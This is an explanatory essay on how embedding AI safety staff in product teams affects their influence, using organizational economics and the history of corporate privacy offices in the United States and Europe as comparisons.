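# Do AI safety teams keep their influence when they are embedded in product organizations?

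## What embedding a safety team means and how its influence can be judged

An AI company's safety function is the people it employs to find, reduce and report the harms its products or models could cause. Some companies gather these people in a central office with its own head, budget and reporting line. Others embed them in the teams that build the product, and many companies do both. Companies often change these arrangements. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

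When a company moves its safety staff into product teams, they hear about plans early, learn how the system really works, and can sometimes fix problems themselves. But they also lose some independence, because their colleagues have a launch date to meet and the manager responsible for that date may now write their performance reviews. Whether they gain or lose influence over the product depends on arrangements that the word "embedded" doesn't specify.

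At a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models), safety work starts well before there is a product to check. According to The Next Web, Johannes Heidecke's job in his two years as OpenAI's head of safety systems covered model alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), rule-based reward systems (written rules that help score a model's answers during training), and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Safety staff also build filters against misuse and monitor how people use a model after release. For them, the team that "builds the product" is often a research team.

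### Five choices and three forms

Centralizing or embedding a safety team involves at least five separate choices: where a specialist works, who sets her pay and promotion, who holds the budget for her work, who signs off on a launch, and who can remove her. A company can combine these in different ways, for example by having her sit among engineers while someone in another building decides her bonus.

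American prosecutors make similar distinctions when they judge whether a company's compliance program exists only on paper. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they ask where the compliance function sits, who it reports to, who reviews its performance and whether the company has refused its requests for resources. An earlier edition also had them ask who decided compliance officers' pay, hiring and firing, and whether control staff in the field reported to headquarters.

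A small hypothetical company shows how the choices combine. Its head of product and head of safety both report to the chief executive. The head of product runs three teams, each with its own manager. The company has six safety specialists.

In the central form, all six work for the head of safety, who controls their budget, pay and jobs. Product teams bring them plans, often late, for a launch review, a required check that a product or model must pass before release. In the embedded form, two specialists join each product team. The team's manager sets their tasks, reviews their work and can dismiss them, while the head of safety, if the post still exists, writes guidance. Under dual reporting, two specialists also join each product team, but they answer to both its manager and the head of safety. The manager directs their daily work, and the head of safety decides on pay, promotion and dismissal.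 Real companies also split these powers in other ways. If specialists report to a head of safety who has no say over their pay or jobs, their position is much closer to the embedded form.

Companies faced the question of where to place risk experts before they had AI safety teams. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes three structures that companies use to manage risks they take on deliberately. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, a board of independent experts challenges each project's engineers and sets the reserves of money and time that the project must hold. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked on Earth could need 50% to 75%. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover their reserves. Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, has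 a small central group that collects risk judgments from staff in workshops and uses them to allocate investment money. JP Morgan Private Bank adopted dual reporting in 2007. Its risk managers work beside the people making the trades and report both to line executives and to an independent central risk function.

Kaplan and Mikes attribute these differences to how quickly risks change. The spacecraft board can meet once or twice a year because its risks come largely from known laws of nature and change slowly, while a single deal can change a bank's exposure. By that reasoning, a lab that releases models every few months probably needs people inside the teams, as the bank does. But Kaplan and Mikes also say that embedded risk managers may "go native" and start making deals instead of questioning them. This is more broadly called capture, when specialists come to serve the goals of the team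 they were meant to check. Kaplan and Mikes rely on the senior risk officer and the chief executive to prevent it, so even their model of dual reporting needs someone at the top who wants it to work. They described companies they had observed and did not compare similar firms that had chosen differently.

### Formal and real authority

Someone who signs a launch form may have very little control over the launch. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. In the paper's model, real authority depends on who has the relevant information.

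In the model, a boss and a subordinate face a set of possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise that probability only through effort they would rather avoid. If the boss is informed, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because his choice benefits her on average and a blind pick could turn out badly. He therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e, even though she always has the right to decide.

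How much she loses by this depends on how far their interests agree. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favorite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1. Her expected return, not counting her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is near 1, she loses little by approving his proposals unread, but she gets almost nothing from them when α is near 0.

A central safety office with the right to approve launches is in the boss's position, and a product team is in the subordinate's. If the office knows little about a model, it will mostly approve what the team submits. An embedded specialist with no right to approve anything can still have real authority over a design choice if her manager knows less about the hazard than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

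In the model, a subordinate has more influence when the boss has too many people to supervise, because she investigates each proposal less. She also checks less carefully when she is in a hurry, as when a product will soon become obsolete. Having more than one superior, as under dual reporting, can reduce or increase the subordinate's influence, since superiors who disagree may veto more proposals, or the subordinate may play them off against each other. The model fits safety work only loosely because it leaves out harm to people outside the company, but its point about information still applies.

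### A worked example

A safety team's influence can be treated as the chance that its staff spot a problem early multiplied by the chance that they prevail once they have raised it. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the two interact.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Spots the problem early | Prevails once it is raised | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
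| Central | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Combined | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Combined, but product teams withhold information | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The embedded and central teams have almost equal influence, but for opposite reasons, so they need different improvements. Raising the embedded team's chance of prevailing by 0.1 increases its influence to 0.28, while raising its chance of spotting problems by 0.1 increases it only to 0.225. The central team gains more from seeing plans earlier, which increases its influence from 0.21 to 0.28.

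The combined figure of 0.56 depends on the generous assumption that a specialist can gain the power to block a launch and still hear everything she heard before. Product teams may start keeping things from her. If that halves her chance of spotting a problem early, combined influence falls to 0.28, which is still slightly higher than for either simple form. If that chance fell below 0.3, the company would do better with its original central office.

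Aghion and Tirole model when a subordinate will share what he knows with his boss. Telling her more makes her more likely to choose for herself, which leaves him with a fraction β of what his own preferred option would have given him. He gains from telling her only if β is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. He therefore keeps quiet when their interests diverge, because β is low, but answering to her can even encourage him to speak when they agree closely. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*, makes a similar argument about chief executives. A chief executive who is open with the board gets better advice but also closer monitoring, and so may tell a tough, independent board less. Both results come from models and don't show how much real teams hold back, though privacy staff whom Mulligan and Bamberger interviewed in *The Modern Privacy Function*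 did say that their access depended on insiders' trust.

Aghion and Tirole mention a partial remedy in a footnote. If some projects would harm the boss, and the subordinate has evidence that the boss can verify, then even an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful projects. A launch review that starts by requiring test results works the same way, because a team that withholds them cannot launch. This secures disclosure before release, but perhaps not early enough for the design to be changed easily.

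### Four tests of influence

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly in a real company, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether the safety team sees plans early, has a way to escalate concerns, has the power to delay or stop a release, and survives a reorganization.

Early access can be judged by when the specialist first saw the plan and what the team could still change at that point. Sitting near the engineers does not guarantee it. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One applied scientist who had worked closely with several product teams found that each brought in the ethics staff at a different stage and shared a different amount with them. Another interviewee, an early hire on a new team, spent much of the time building relationships and relied on "folk knowledge" to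 find out what needed an audit.

Escalation means taking a disagreement to a more senior decision-maker. Without it, an embedded specialist who disagrees with her manager has no way to challenge the manager's decision. Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice ask whether compliance staff have a direct line to the board or its audit committee, how often they meet, and whether senior managers attend. Rank also matters. Several practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said they were listened to because of their seniority, and a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said that more senior people made the decisions. An escalation route that only senior staff dare to use does little to help a junior specialist alone in a product team.

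Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff consistently had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Before one major launch, a team brought in to help was told it had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Formal authority to delay or stop a release doesn't have to be a veto. The spacecraft board, for example, gets much of its power from controlling reserves.

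Counting blocked launches is a poor measure by itself. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves when they expect to be overruled. If a safety office has never blocked a launch, it may be powerless, or product teams may be fixing problems before they ask for approval. It is better to ask, as Justice Department prosecutors do, whether the company stopped, modified or further scrutinized any deals because of compliance concerns. A dated record of a changed release is stronger evidence of influence than a series of approvals.

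The last test is whether a team's influence lasts after the people who granted it leave. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after speaking to the researchers. At one company, a volunteer informally took over part of a laid-off employee's work. A team may keep its name, but its influence survives only if it also keeps its access, escalation route and stopping power, along with enough staff to use them.

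Most of what researchers know about such teams comes from the teams' own accounts. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, and many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to said they could see little of how product teams reached their final decisions. Staff can sincerely overestimate or underestimate their own influence, which is a good reason to prefer dates and decision records where they exist.

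### Why privacy offices are a useful comparison

Companies have faced the same problem with their privacy offices for some thirty years. A privacy office, usually led by a chief privacy officer (CPO), guides how a company collects, uses, shares and deletes personal information. According to *Home sweet home or location, location, location*, published by the IAPP, the field's main professional association, a privacy office often includes privacy engineers, analysts and legal advisers, and it both helps the company decide how to process data and checks that the company obeys the law.

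One of its main tools is the privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of what personal information a new system will collect, why, who will see it, what could go wrong and what the designers will do about it. Staff in U.S. federal agencies told Mulligan and Bamberger that a good assessment goes through repeated rounds, and that the privacy specialist has to work with legal, program and technical staff while the project is taking shape. A specialist who joins a week before launch can do little more than describe what others have already decided.

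Outside pressure can strengthen a privacy office. Under a consent order, a binding settlement with a regulator, a company accepts conditions that often last twenty years. These may include running a privacy program and submitting to outside assessments. A privacy officer can then cite a legal duty, while a safety specialist may be able to cite only company policy.

Privacy teams closely resemble AI safety teams in other respects. Both question products that earn money, on behalf of people outside the company, and the harm is often hard to quantify beforehand. Companies also face the same choice about where to place them. IAPP's *Where should privacy sit within an organization* describes specialists inside technology teams as valuable and perhaps essential, but recommends placing the privacy function in legal or compliance. Often the same people now do both jobs. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance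 Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond privacy, and 68% of that group had taken on AI governance, which is a little over half of all respondents.

Ahlawat and colleagues also point to research on failures, in which privacy offices produced symbolic compliance, meaning policies, roles and paperwork that signal obedience to a rule without changing what the company does. The comparison with AI safety is also limited because the timing differs. A privacy officer can usually do her work before a product reaches its users, but a frontier lab may settle the most important safety questions during training, months before anyone schedules a launch review.

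## How chief privacy officers gained authority

In the early 1990s, middle managers handled privacy at large American companies. H. Jeff Smith, who studied seven companies for a book published in 1994, found that senior executives rarely considered privacy when making decisions about technology or new business. One manager told him that if anybody worried about a new use of personal information, it was the manager and a few colleagues at the same level. They usually didn't know the right answer and would "just try something".

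In *Privacy in Europe* (2013), Bamberger and Mulligan use Smith's findings as the baseline for their research into how privacy officers gained power. In an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove about their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they said that the managers of that earlier period lacked both expertise and status, and that staff often ignored the privacy policies that existed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these managers had no formal authority and little real authority, because they knew little that their bosses didn't.

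Companies began to appoint chief privacy officers around 2000. By 2005, half of the privacy professionals in a salary survey that Bamberger and Mulligan cite were directors or above, and 42% said their department reported directly to a top executive. The profession then grew quickly. IAPP took more than ten years to gain its first 10,000 members and only two to gain the next 10,000, according to the *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2015*, a survey of nearly 800 privacy professionals. The average privacy program in the survey was still only seven years old, and just under a quarter of respondents had created the program at their own organization. Only 36% of program leaders worked on nothing else.

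### Whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed

Bamberger and Mulligan began their interviews in 2008 in the United States, where, according to *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, nobody had done a sustained study of how companies managed privacy since Smith's. They then moved on to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their 2013 article reports more than sixty interviews, and *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* reports almost one hundred. By the time they spoke to Solove, the total was over one hundred.

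These totals include regulators, outside lawyers and engineers, so the number of companies is much smaller. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* describes interviews with the privacy heads of nine companies. For Spain, Bamberger and Mulligan list the ranks of seven officers and warn that the sample is too small to generalize from.

Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies by reputation. Academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates, consultants and journalists who worked on privacy named the people they regarded as leaders in the field, most of whom worked for large firms. The first interviews usually lasted 90 to 135 minutes. Bamberger and Mulligan asked how each company defined privacy, how it organized the work, and which forces inside and outside the firm had shaped both. They also read organization charts, training materials and process documents, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry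 out the policies.

A study of admired companies can show what a strong privacy office looks like, but not how common such offices are or whether companies with poor records were organized the same way. The privacy officers were describing their own work and had reason to present it as influential, although the documents and the conversations with engineers provided a partial check on their accounts. Bamberger and Mulligan say they did not set out to measure how well any company or country protected privacy. Their research is therefore good evidence about access, rank and staffing, but weaker evidence about whether products changed. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) later questioned how much of this work reached the engineers who design products.

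### The board, the outside world and the business units

Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the leading privacy programs shared three features: the board paid attention to privacy, a high-ranking officer worked inside and outside the company, and trained staff were spread throughout the business.

Some officers dealt directly with board members. One German officer gave an hour of individual training to each of about 70 senior people worldwide, including the members of the board. Another had always reported to a board member, at first the one responsible for finance. This officer gained influence when the company made a different board member responsible for privacy, legal affairs and compliance. The officer said that the board was "number driven", but that it now had a member who would ask the others to wait and think about something else.

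The second feature is what Bamberger and Mulligan call a "boundary-spanning" officer. The American officers they interviewed spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as government officials, advocates and privacy officers at other firms. This outside work was a large part of why executives deferred to the officers. American privacy law left many questions open and customers' expectations kept changing, so executives couldn't work out for themselves what a good program required. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means", which gave the officer a good deal of authority.

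Contacts at other companies also made up for small budgets. One American officer had no hope of getting $500,000 for a research project on customer consent, but companies with better-funded programs shared what they had learned. Another interviewee thought companies shared this knowledge because privacy was worth more to the industry than to any single firm.

A German privacy officer explained why the third feature, trained staff in the business units, mattered. The officer started alone at headquarters, with 22 data protection staff scattered elsewhere in the company. The officer, a lawyer, wrote fifteen guidelines and policies in one day, but they had "absolutely no effect" because nobody was there to help put them into practice.

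Other German companies put privacy advice into a form that engineers could use. One sent a lawyer and a technical specialist together to advise each project. On web tracking, for example, the specialist could tell programmers that they didn't need cookies that stayed on a user's computer. The pair then wrote this up as a requirement that later projects could reuse.

Staff in the business units help a privacy office spot problems early, while access to the board and a strong reputation outside the company help it prevail. Most privacy offices probably did not have both kinds of support. In the 2015 survey by IAPP and EY, 83% of respondents said they worked with their organization's information security staff and 79% with its lawyers, but only 40% worked with product managers and 24% with product engineers. Some respondents worked for governments or other organizations without products in the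 usual sense, which lowers the last two figures. Still, the privacy staff at many organizations dealt mainly with other specialists.

### Whom the embedded staff answered to

All the American privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed wanted trained people inside each business unit. At one company, 20 people worked only on privacy and 300 more handled it within their units. Another had 30 to 40 people working on privacy full-time and 400 part-time. Most members of these networks were therefore ordinary employees who had some privacy training and handled privacy in addition to their main jobs.

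Reporting lines for privacy staff varied. Some companies gave every business unit a privacy lead who reported to the CPO but took part in the unit's decisions and helped design its products. At others, privacy experts covered a subject or a region and generally reported to an executive other than the CPO. In a mixed version, one lead expert reported to the CPO, while the employees who managed privacy in the business units did not report to the CPO directly.

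In Germany, companies had between four and seventeen people reporting directly to the privacy officer, and between four and three hundred other trained staff. Some of the other staff reported only to the head of their business unit, while the rest also reported indirectly to the privacy officer. Dual reporting was one of several arrangements, even at companies that privacy experts admired.

Privacy officers found other ways to influence people they did not manage. American CPOs involved business executives in drafting privacy policies and then held them responsible for following those policies. One said that the privacy team's job was to enable the business to comply, and that if the team heard bad news about a unit, it would have the unit audited. A German officer used the company's existing procedure for funding new software. Projects got money only if the privacy office approved, and the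 officer thought it would have been almost impossible to build such a procedure for privacy alone. Like the spacecraft board that Kaplan and Mikes describe, this office drew its power from control over money, so an embedded employee who raised a concern didn't have to win the argument by herself.

A few German officers preferred to keep their experts in a central team. They believed that data protection officers' independence under German law required this, and one argued that people inside business operations could not reliably attest that the company was complying.

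The French officers had mostly built central offices too, and two of them saw a drawback. One knew about every expensive project, because company procedures sent those to the privacy office. But the officer was sure that some cheaper projects, which could also do serious harm if handled badly, went ahead without the office knowing about them.

### Why the strongest officers were in the United States and Germany

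Bamberger and Mulligan found the most powerful privacy officers in Germany and the United States, which they had not expected. Germany had a comprehensive data protection law, while the United States had separate laws for particular industries and no dedicated privacy regulator. Yet the leading companies in both countries had senior privacy officers who had access to the board and their own staff throughout the business.

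Their explanation is that companies had to work out for themselves what privacy required. The main American regulator was the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices of any kind. It began holding workshops on online privacy in 1995 and later brought cases against companies, including some that had disclosed their practices to customers. A company could follow every specific privacy statute and still get into trouble. So it needed someone who could predict what the Commission, advocates and the public would object to next, and that person had to know about new products early enough to change them.

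In France, by contrast, the regulator supplied much of the expertise. It wrote detailed rules for particular uses of data, and one French officer complained that it wanted to list the permitted items one by one, such as last name, first name and gender. A company facing such rules mostly needs a lawyer to read them. Although the French interviewees were supposed to be leaders in their field, more than half worked on privacy only part of the time. Few had more than one or two full-time privacy staff in France, and none described embedding dedicated privacy experts in business units. One recalled starting out "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss.

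Spanish officers faced equally detailed rules and larger fines. Many believed that full compliance was impossible. One company measured its compliance at 82% on a dashboard and treated the remaining 18% as a risk it had chosen to accept. Another interviewee said that companies with millions of customers set aside money for fines as if they were a tax. Most Spanish officers were lawyers with little access to the board, and business managers could regard their advice as one more legal obstacle. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that privacy leads in the United Kingdom came from lower levels of management, and that companies there did less to build privacy into their decisions than those in Germany or the United States.

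An interviewee who dealt with customers in both Spain and Germany gave an example of how detailed rules can discourage thought. The security provisions of the German law were an appendix of about ten points, far less detailed than the Spanish rules, but German customers asked many more questions about security. Spanish customers typically wanted a promise that the supplier would comply with the law, and didn't want to hear how it would do so.

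This account is plausible, but a comparison of five countries can't isolate the effect of vague rules. German employees, for example, have unusual power. Their elected works councils can block systems that monitor staff, and the boards of large companies include employee representatives. American companies faced well-organized privacy advocates, who could ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Without such groups, vague rules might leave companies free to do less or to comply only symbolically.

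Publicity about failures seems to have helped privacy officers almost everywhere. By the time of the research, 45 American states required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their information. Lapses that companies could once have kept quiet became news, and boards started to ask about them. German law had for decades required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, but German interviewees said the job had gained its full power only recently, after scandals and new disclosure rules. In Spain, a privacy officer hired after a complaint said the fine mattered less than the damage the press could do. Several French officers said publicity about recent inspections had helped persuade their companies to strengthen the privacy function.

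Privacy officers could also use outsiders more directly. When managers did "not want to understand" the privacy team's advice, one German officer took them to a meeting with the regulator. Professional associations told officers what other companies did, which helped them argue with managers who thought a request excessive. Several Spanish and French officers used American examples to ask for a larger role.

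### Yahoo's two responses

Bamberger and Mulligan open their book with the internet company Yahoo. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, and led to his imprisonment. Human rights and journalism organizations condemned the company, and its leaders were called moral "pygmies" at a congressional hearing. When the U.S. National Security Agency demanded information about Yahoo's customers several years later, Yahoo fought the demand in the secret court that handles intelligence cases.

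Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove in an interview that Yahoo had changed between the two events, although the law on the books had not. The company had given more power and resources to its privacy staff and the staff who handled law enforcement requests. It had also started a Business and Human Rights program that covered privacy and freedom of expression. They argue that these changes allowed Yahoo to recognize a government demand as a human rights question that needed a strategic decision, when it might once have treated the demand as routine legal work.

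The two cases differ in other ways, however. The demands came from different governments, and a company can resist a demand in American courts in ways that may not be possible in China. The public condemnation could also have made Yahoo's executives more willing to fight, regardless of who worked for them. It is more telling that Yahoo had made these changes before the second demand arrived. Otherwise, it might have had nobody who both knew enough to see what was at stake and had the standing to raise it with senior management.

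### Trusted insiders and senior officers

Fighting a government in court requires authority at the top of a company. Most privacy work is much more routine, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that it depends on "trusted insider status, not independence". When privacy enters high-level debate, people come to see it as a policy choice that has political consequences and affects profits. Privacy staff then risk looking like opponents to the colleagues whose projects they need to see.

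Privacy officers in U.S. federal agencies described a tension between working inside the bureaucracy and staying independent of it. They wanted privacy "de-politicized" and made part of the bureaucracy's normal routines. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," said one, who thought privacy staff had to be inside to protect anything once a project was under way. But the officers also wanted to keep some independent oversight, and they wanted the privacy specialist to have enough status and experience to be heard.

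Mulligan and Bamberger propose dividing privacy work between embedded employees and a senior officer. The embedded employees, who have privacy training and whom colleagues see as part of the business team, do the daily work. The senior officer takes part in arguments about what the company values. Embedded employees can then keep their colleagues' trust because they don't have to lead serious disputes. This works only if they can safely escalate those disputes.

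The quotations that support this argument come from government agencies, where colleagues don't have sales targets. An insider at a company may find it harder to stay trusted while objecting to something that would earn money. The German interviews offer some evidence from companies, but it is mixed. Most of the officers found embedded staff essential, but some also valued their legal independence because it let them give a neutral judgment and leave managers responsible for acting on it. One of them acknowledged that managers were "relatively free" to decide against the privacy office's recommendations.

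### Reporting lines and staffing since 2015

Privacy officers have moved closer to the top of their organizations since the early surveys. In the *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023*, more than half of respondents said they reported directly to their company's top executives, compared with 42% in the 2005 survey, though the comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ. In the 2023 report, 78% also said their most senior privacy leader was within the top five levels of the organization, but in a large company the fifth level can be far from the chief executive.

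A less direct reporting line to the chief executive doesn't necessarily make a privacy office weak. In 2015 Mark Keddie, chief privacy officer of the British telecommunications company BT, reported to the chief compliance officer, who reported to the chief executive through the general counsel. Keddie still had a team of 26 and ran mandatory yearly training for staff whose jobs involved personal data, with separate versions for groups such as product developers, lawyers and call center workers. He said people had begun coming to the privacy team on their own initiative. This is again an officer's account of his own program, but it suggests a privacy office can get involved early through regular contact with product teams as well as through rank.

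Privacy has also become part of a wider field, which IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) calls "digital governance". The report drew on more than 600 responses from 45 countries and territories. Privacy teams may be shrinking at the same time. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in technology auditing, security and governance, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median size of a privacy team had fallen from eight people to five in a year. Some of that drop could reflect a change in who answered, but half of the respondents also expected their privacy budget to fall in the next twelve months. ISACA also found that 47% thought their team had too few people in technical roles, and 37% thought the same of legal and compliance roles.

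Board support appears to offer privacy teams some protection. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* covers a survey in which 29% of respondents whose boards gave privacy adequate priority expected a larger budget, compared with 14% of those whose boards did not. Respondents at organizations with a chief privacy officer were also more likely to say their board took privacy seriously. But boards that already care about privacy may be more likely to appoint such an officer, so the appointment may not be the cause of their support.

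In 2026, ISACA found that 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy adequate priority, even as privacy teams shrank. An organization can evidently keep privacy on the board's agenda while cutting the staff who work with product teams. Its privacy officer could still take a dispute to the board, but would hear about fewer of the projects worth disputing.

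## Why privacy policies often failed to reach engineers

A chief privacy officer can have good policies and the board's support while the engineers who design the products barely know the policies exist. Bamberger and Mulligan relied mainly on what privacy officers told them, while Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, interviewed people who were supposed to carry out the policies. Over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman spoke with nearly 80 technologists, including engineers, programmers and web designers, and with 14 outside lawyers who advised companies on privacy. *Designing Without Privacy* draws on forty of these interviews, mostly with people who had worked in the technology industry.

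Waldman found his first interviewees through recommendations, which tend to produce a group of similar people, so he also approached strangers at technology conferences. In the end, only about a third of the interviewees came through recommendations. No African American technologists took part. All but one interviewee wanted some anonymity, many because they were applying for jobs in the industry or planned to. Waldman says his results don't describe all engineers or all lawyers. The interviews can show how a privacy policy fails to reach a product, but not how often this happens.

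### What engineers understood by privacy

The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's research talked about keeping customers' trust. Many of the engineers in Waldman's research defined privacy much more narrowly. Nine said it meant encryption, and several others described it in similar terms. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data, but it doesn't limit what data the company itself collects or how the company uses it.

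Other technologists, especially those who had moved up to lead teams, thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data. Almost all the outside lawyers agreed. One said she wrote privacy policies for the Federal Trade Commission because nobody else read them. Under either definition of privacy, an engineer could finish the privacy work without changing what the product collected.

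Training did little to correct this. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many didn't know of any checklist or assessment they were supposed to use, although the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had described such tools with some pride. An engineer from a large sharing-economy company thought such tools would have prevented some problems, but had never been offered any.

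Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist. One knew that the company had assigned his team a privacy contact but had never heard from him. A senior technologist in Silicon Valley made every privacy decision alone and assumed that there was someone, "on paper", to consult. Engineers at these companies made the privacy decisions in practice, even though the privacy office had formal authority.

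The lawyers, meanwhile, waited for questions. Lawyers at outside firms could spot subtle problems, such as the risks in retailers' plans to link loyalty programs with facial tracking, but one said there was nothing to do "unless someone raises the issue to me". Lawyers employed by technology companies also said they let designers come to them. This works only if designers can recognize a privacy problem, and an engineer who thinks encryption takes care of privacy has no reason to ask.

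Some engineers preferred to keep lawyers away. A senior product manager worried that every extra person in the design process would push it off course and the team would get the blame for missing its goals. In an interview with IAPP, Waldman described engineers who accepted that privacy was important but thought it was somebody else's job. A large central office may encourage this attitude. Zhao, Wang and Zhao interviewed only four product managers for *Mapping Privacy Responsibilities in Agile Development* (2024), but the two at larger companies left privacy mostly to dedicated teams or central systems.

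### Profit, separation and turnover

Waldman partly blames weak law, vague ideas of privacy and the way universities train engineers. He also identifies three causes in how companies organize their work.

One reason is that companies put profit first. Many technology companies earn money from personal data, so limits on collecting it look like limits on revenue. A security breach also threatens revenue, and executives made sure that engineers knew it. Collecting too much data posed no such obvious threat. A former Google and Microsoft engineer told Waldman that Google cared about users "only as it affected the bottom line". At start-ups, privacy problems were treated like other engineering tasks, and speed and features came first. One programmer had a thousand things to do, and privacy "wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done."

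Waldman thinks executives can change these priorities, citing two large technology companies. At one, where executives took privacy and social responsibility seriously, engineers recognized privacy problems and were prepared to delay or cancel a release that fell short of the company's standards. At the other, engineers struggled even to say what privacy was. He told IAPP that the "biggest difference" between companies was how strongly they endorsed their own privacy procedures. But Waldman doesn't name the two companies or any cancelled release, so outsiders can't check his account.

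Waldman's second cause is the separation of departments. Many engineers worked in teams of engineers, under a lead engineer who also reported to an engineer. A former Facebook employee said it was easy to go a year without talking to anyone else. Waldman cites research by Andrew Inkpen and Eric Tsang, who found that this kind of separation erodes trust and that people then stop sharing information. Engineers come to resent advice from outside the team, and the privacy staff, who know little about the engineers' work, resort to checking forms.

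The last organizational cause Waldman gives is turnover among engineers, which he links to exhausting hours. He relies on Amy Edmondson, a scholar of teamwork, who argues that people need repeated contact before they trust one another enough to question each other's assumptions. If half a team leaves in a year, a privacy specialist has to rebuild that trust with colleagues who don't know her. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests more on research about teams in general than on what the engineers said about privacy.

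### Google and a financial services firm

Google created a privacy team in 2010 after several privacy failures, and it has often cited the team's size as a sign of its commitment. On paper, privacy representatives worked inside design teams, much as Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers favored. But former employees told Waldman, whose account covers 2010 to 2016, that the privacy team often worked as a separate department that cleared designs at the end, along with legal and marketing.

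The former employees also said that the privacy team concentrated on security. One recalled that the team would ask whether a design could be hacked, and the conversation ended when the answer was no. Another remembered a manager saying that privacy had "checked the boxes" and work could go ahead. Three had the impression that the privacy staff didn't want to get in the engineers' way. A very secure product could therefore pass Google's launch review even if it collected far too much data. These accounts come from a handful of people at a huge company, who may have missed good work that the privacy team did elsewhere.

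Waldman contrasts Google with a large financial services firm, where each design team included a "risk and security" representative. Teams also had artistic designers, someone from finance, and a manager without a technical background who handled links with other departments. The engineers said they learned from these colleagues. For instance, the finance employee told them how cluttered his coworkers' desks were and how quickly they used the product, and the team changed the design as a result.

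This is weaker evidence for embedding privacy staff than it first appears. The person who changed the design worked in finance and was helping the team build something that people like him would want to use, whereas a privacy specialist may have to tell the team to collect less data or release the product later. Waldman infers that a privacy specialist could raise concerns in much the same way, but he acknowledges that the team's own representative was really a security expert. The firm's experience suggests that engineers will listen to an outsider who sits in their meetings and improves their product, but it doesn't show whether they would listen to one whose advice limits or delays it.

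### Companies under demanding consent orders

Regulators can make it expensive to ignore such advice. Google and Facebook were both subject to Federal Trade Commission orders, but Waldman says that neither had a particularly good reputation for privacy. He saw better results where an order demanded more than a general "comprehensive privacy program" and where executives and managers committed to complying. Employees at those companies were much better at describing specific ways they built privacy into their designs than employees at companies where an order had led only to a fine or to one or two new hires.

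One engineer told Waldman that longtime employees remembered working under the order and that nobody wanted to be responsible for another. A designer who worked on AI said everyone took privacy seriously, from the design team up to the chief executive. A strict order seems to work partly by making engineers' own managers care about privacy, so the privacy specialist is no longer the only one who worries about it.

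Waldman kept the names of these companies confidential, so nobody can compare the orders with the products. The two interviews he quotes took place on August 6 and 7, 2017, the same days as his interviews at the company with committed executives. If all these interviews were at the same company, the order may have produced the executives' commitment, or the executives might have achieved the same results without the order. Engineers who can describe a good practice also don't necessarily follow it.

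### How both accounts can be true

Waldman presents his findings as a limit on Bamberger and Mulligan's account rather than a refutation. He describes a narrative "running in parallel" to theirs and says that theirs is "not yet fully realized". He accepts that many privacy officers work hard to persuade boards and executives, but argues that neither the chief privacy officer nor the privacy leads in the business units design anything, so their policies matter only if the designers adopt them.

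The two studies also drew on different people, but both accounts could be accurate even at a single company. One of Bamberger and Mulligan's companies had three hundred trained privacy contacts in its business units. Most engineers at a large firm with that many contacts could still go years without meeting one.

Waldman also points to products that suggest a gap between policy and design. When players signed in to the first version of the game Pokémon Go with a Google account, the game gained full access to that account, including email and stored documents. Its developers called the broad permissions "erroneous". But Waldman did not study how the developers organized their privacy work, so we can't tell from this example which arrangement would have caught the mistake.

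### Volunteers inside software teams

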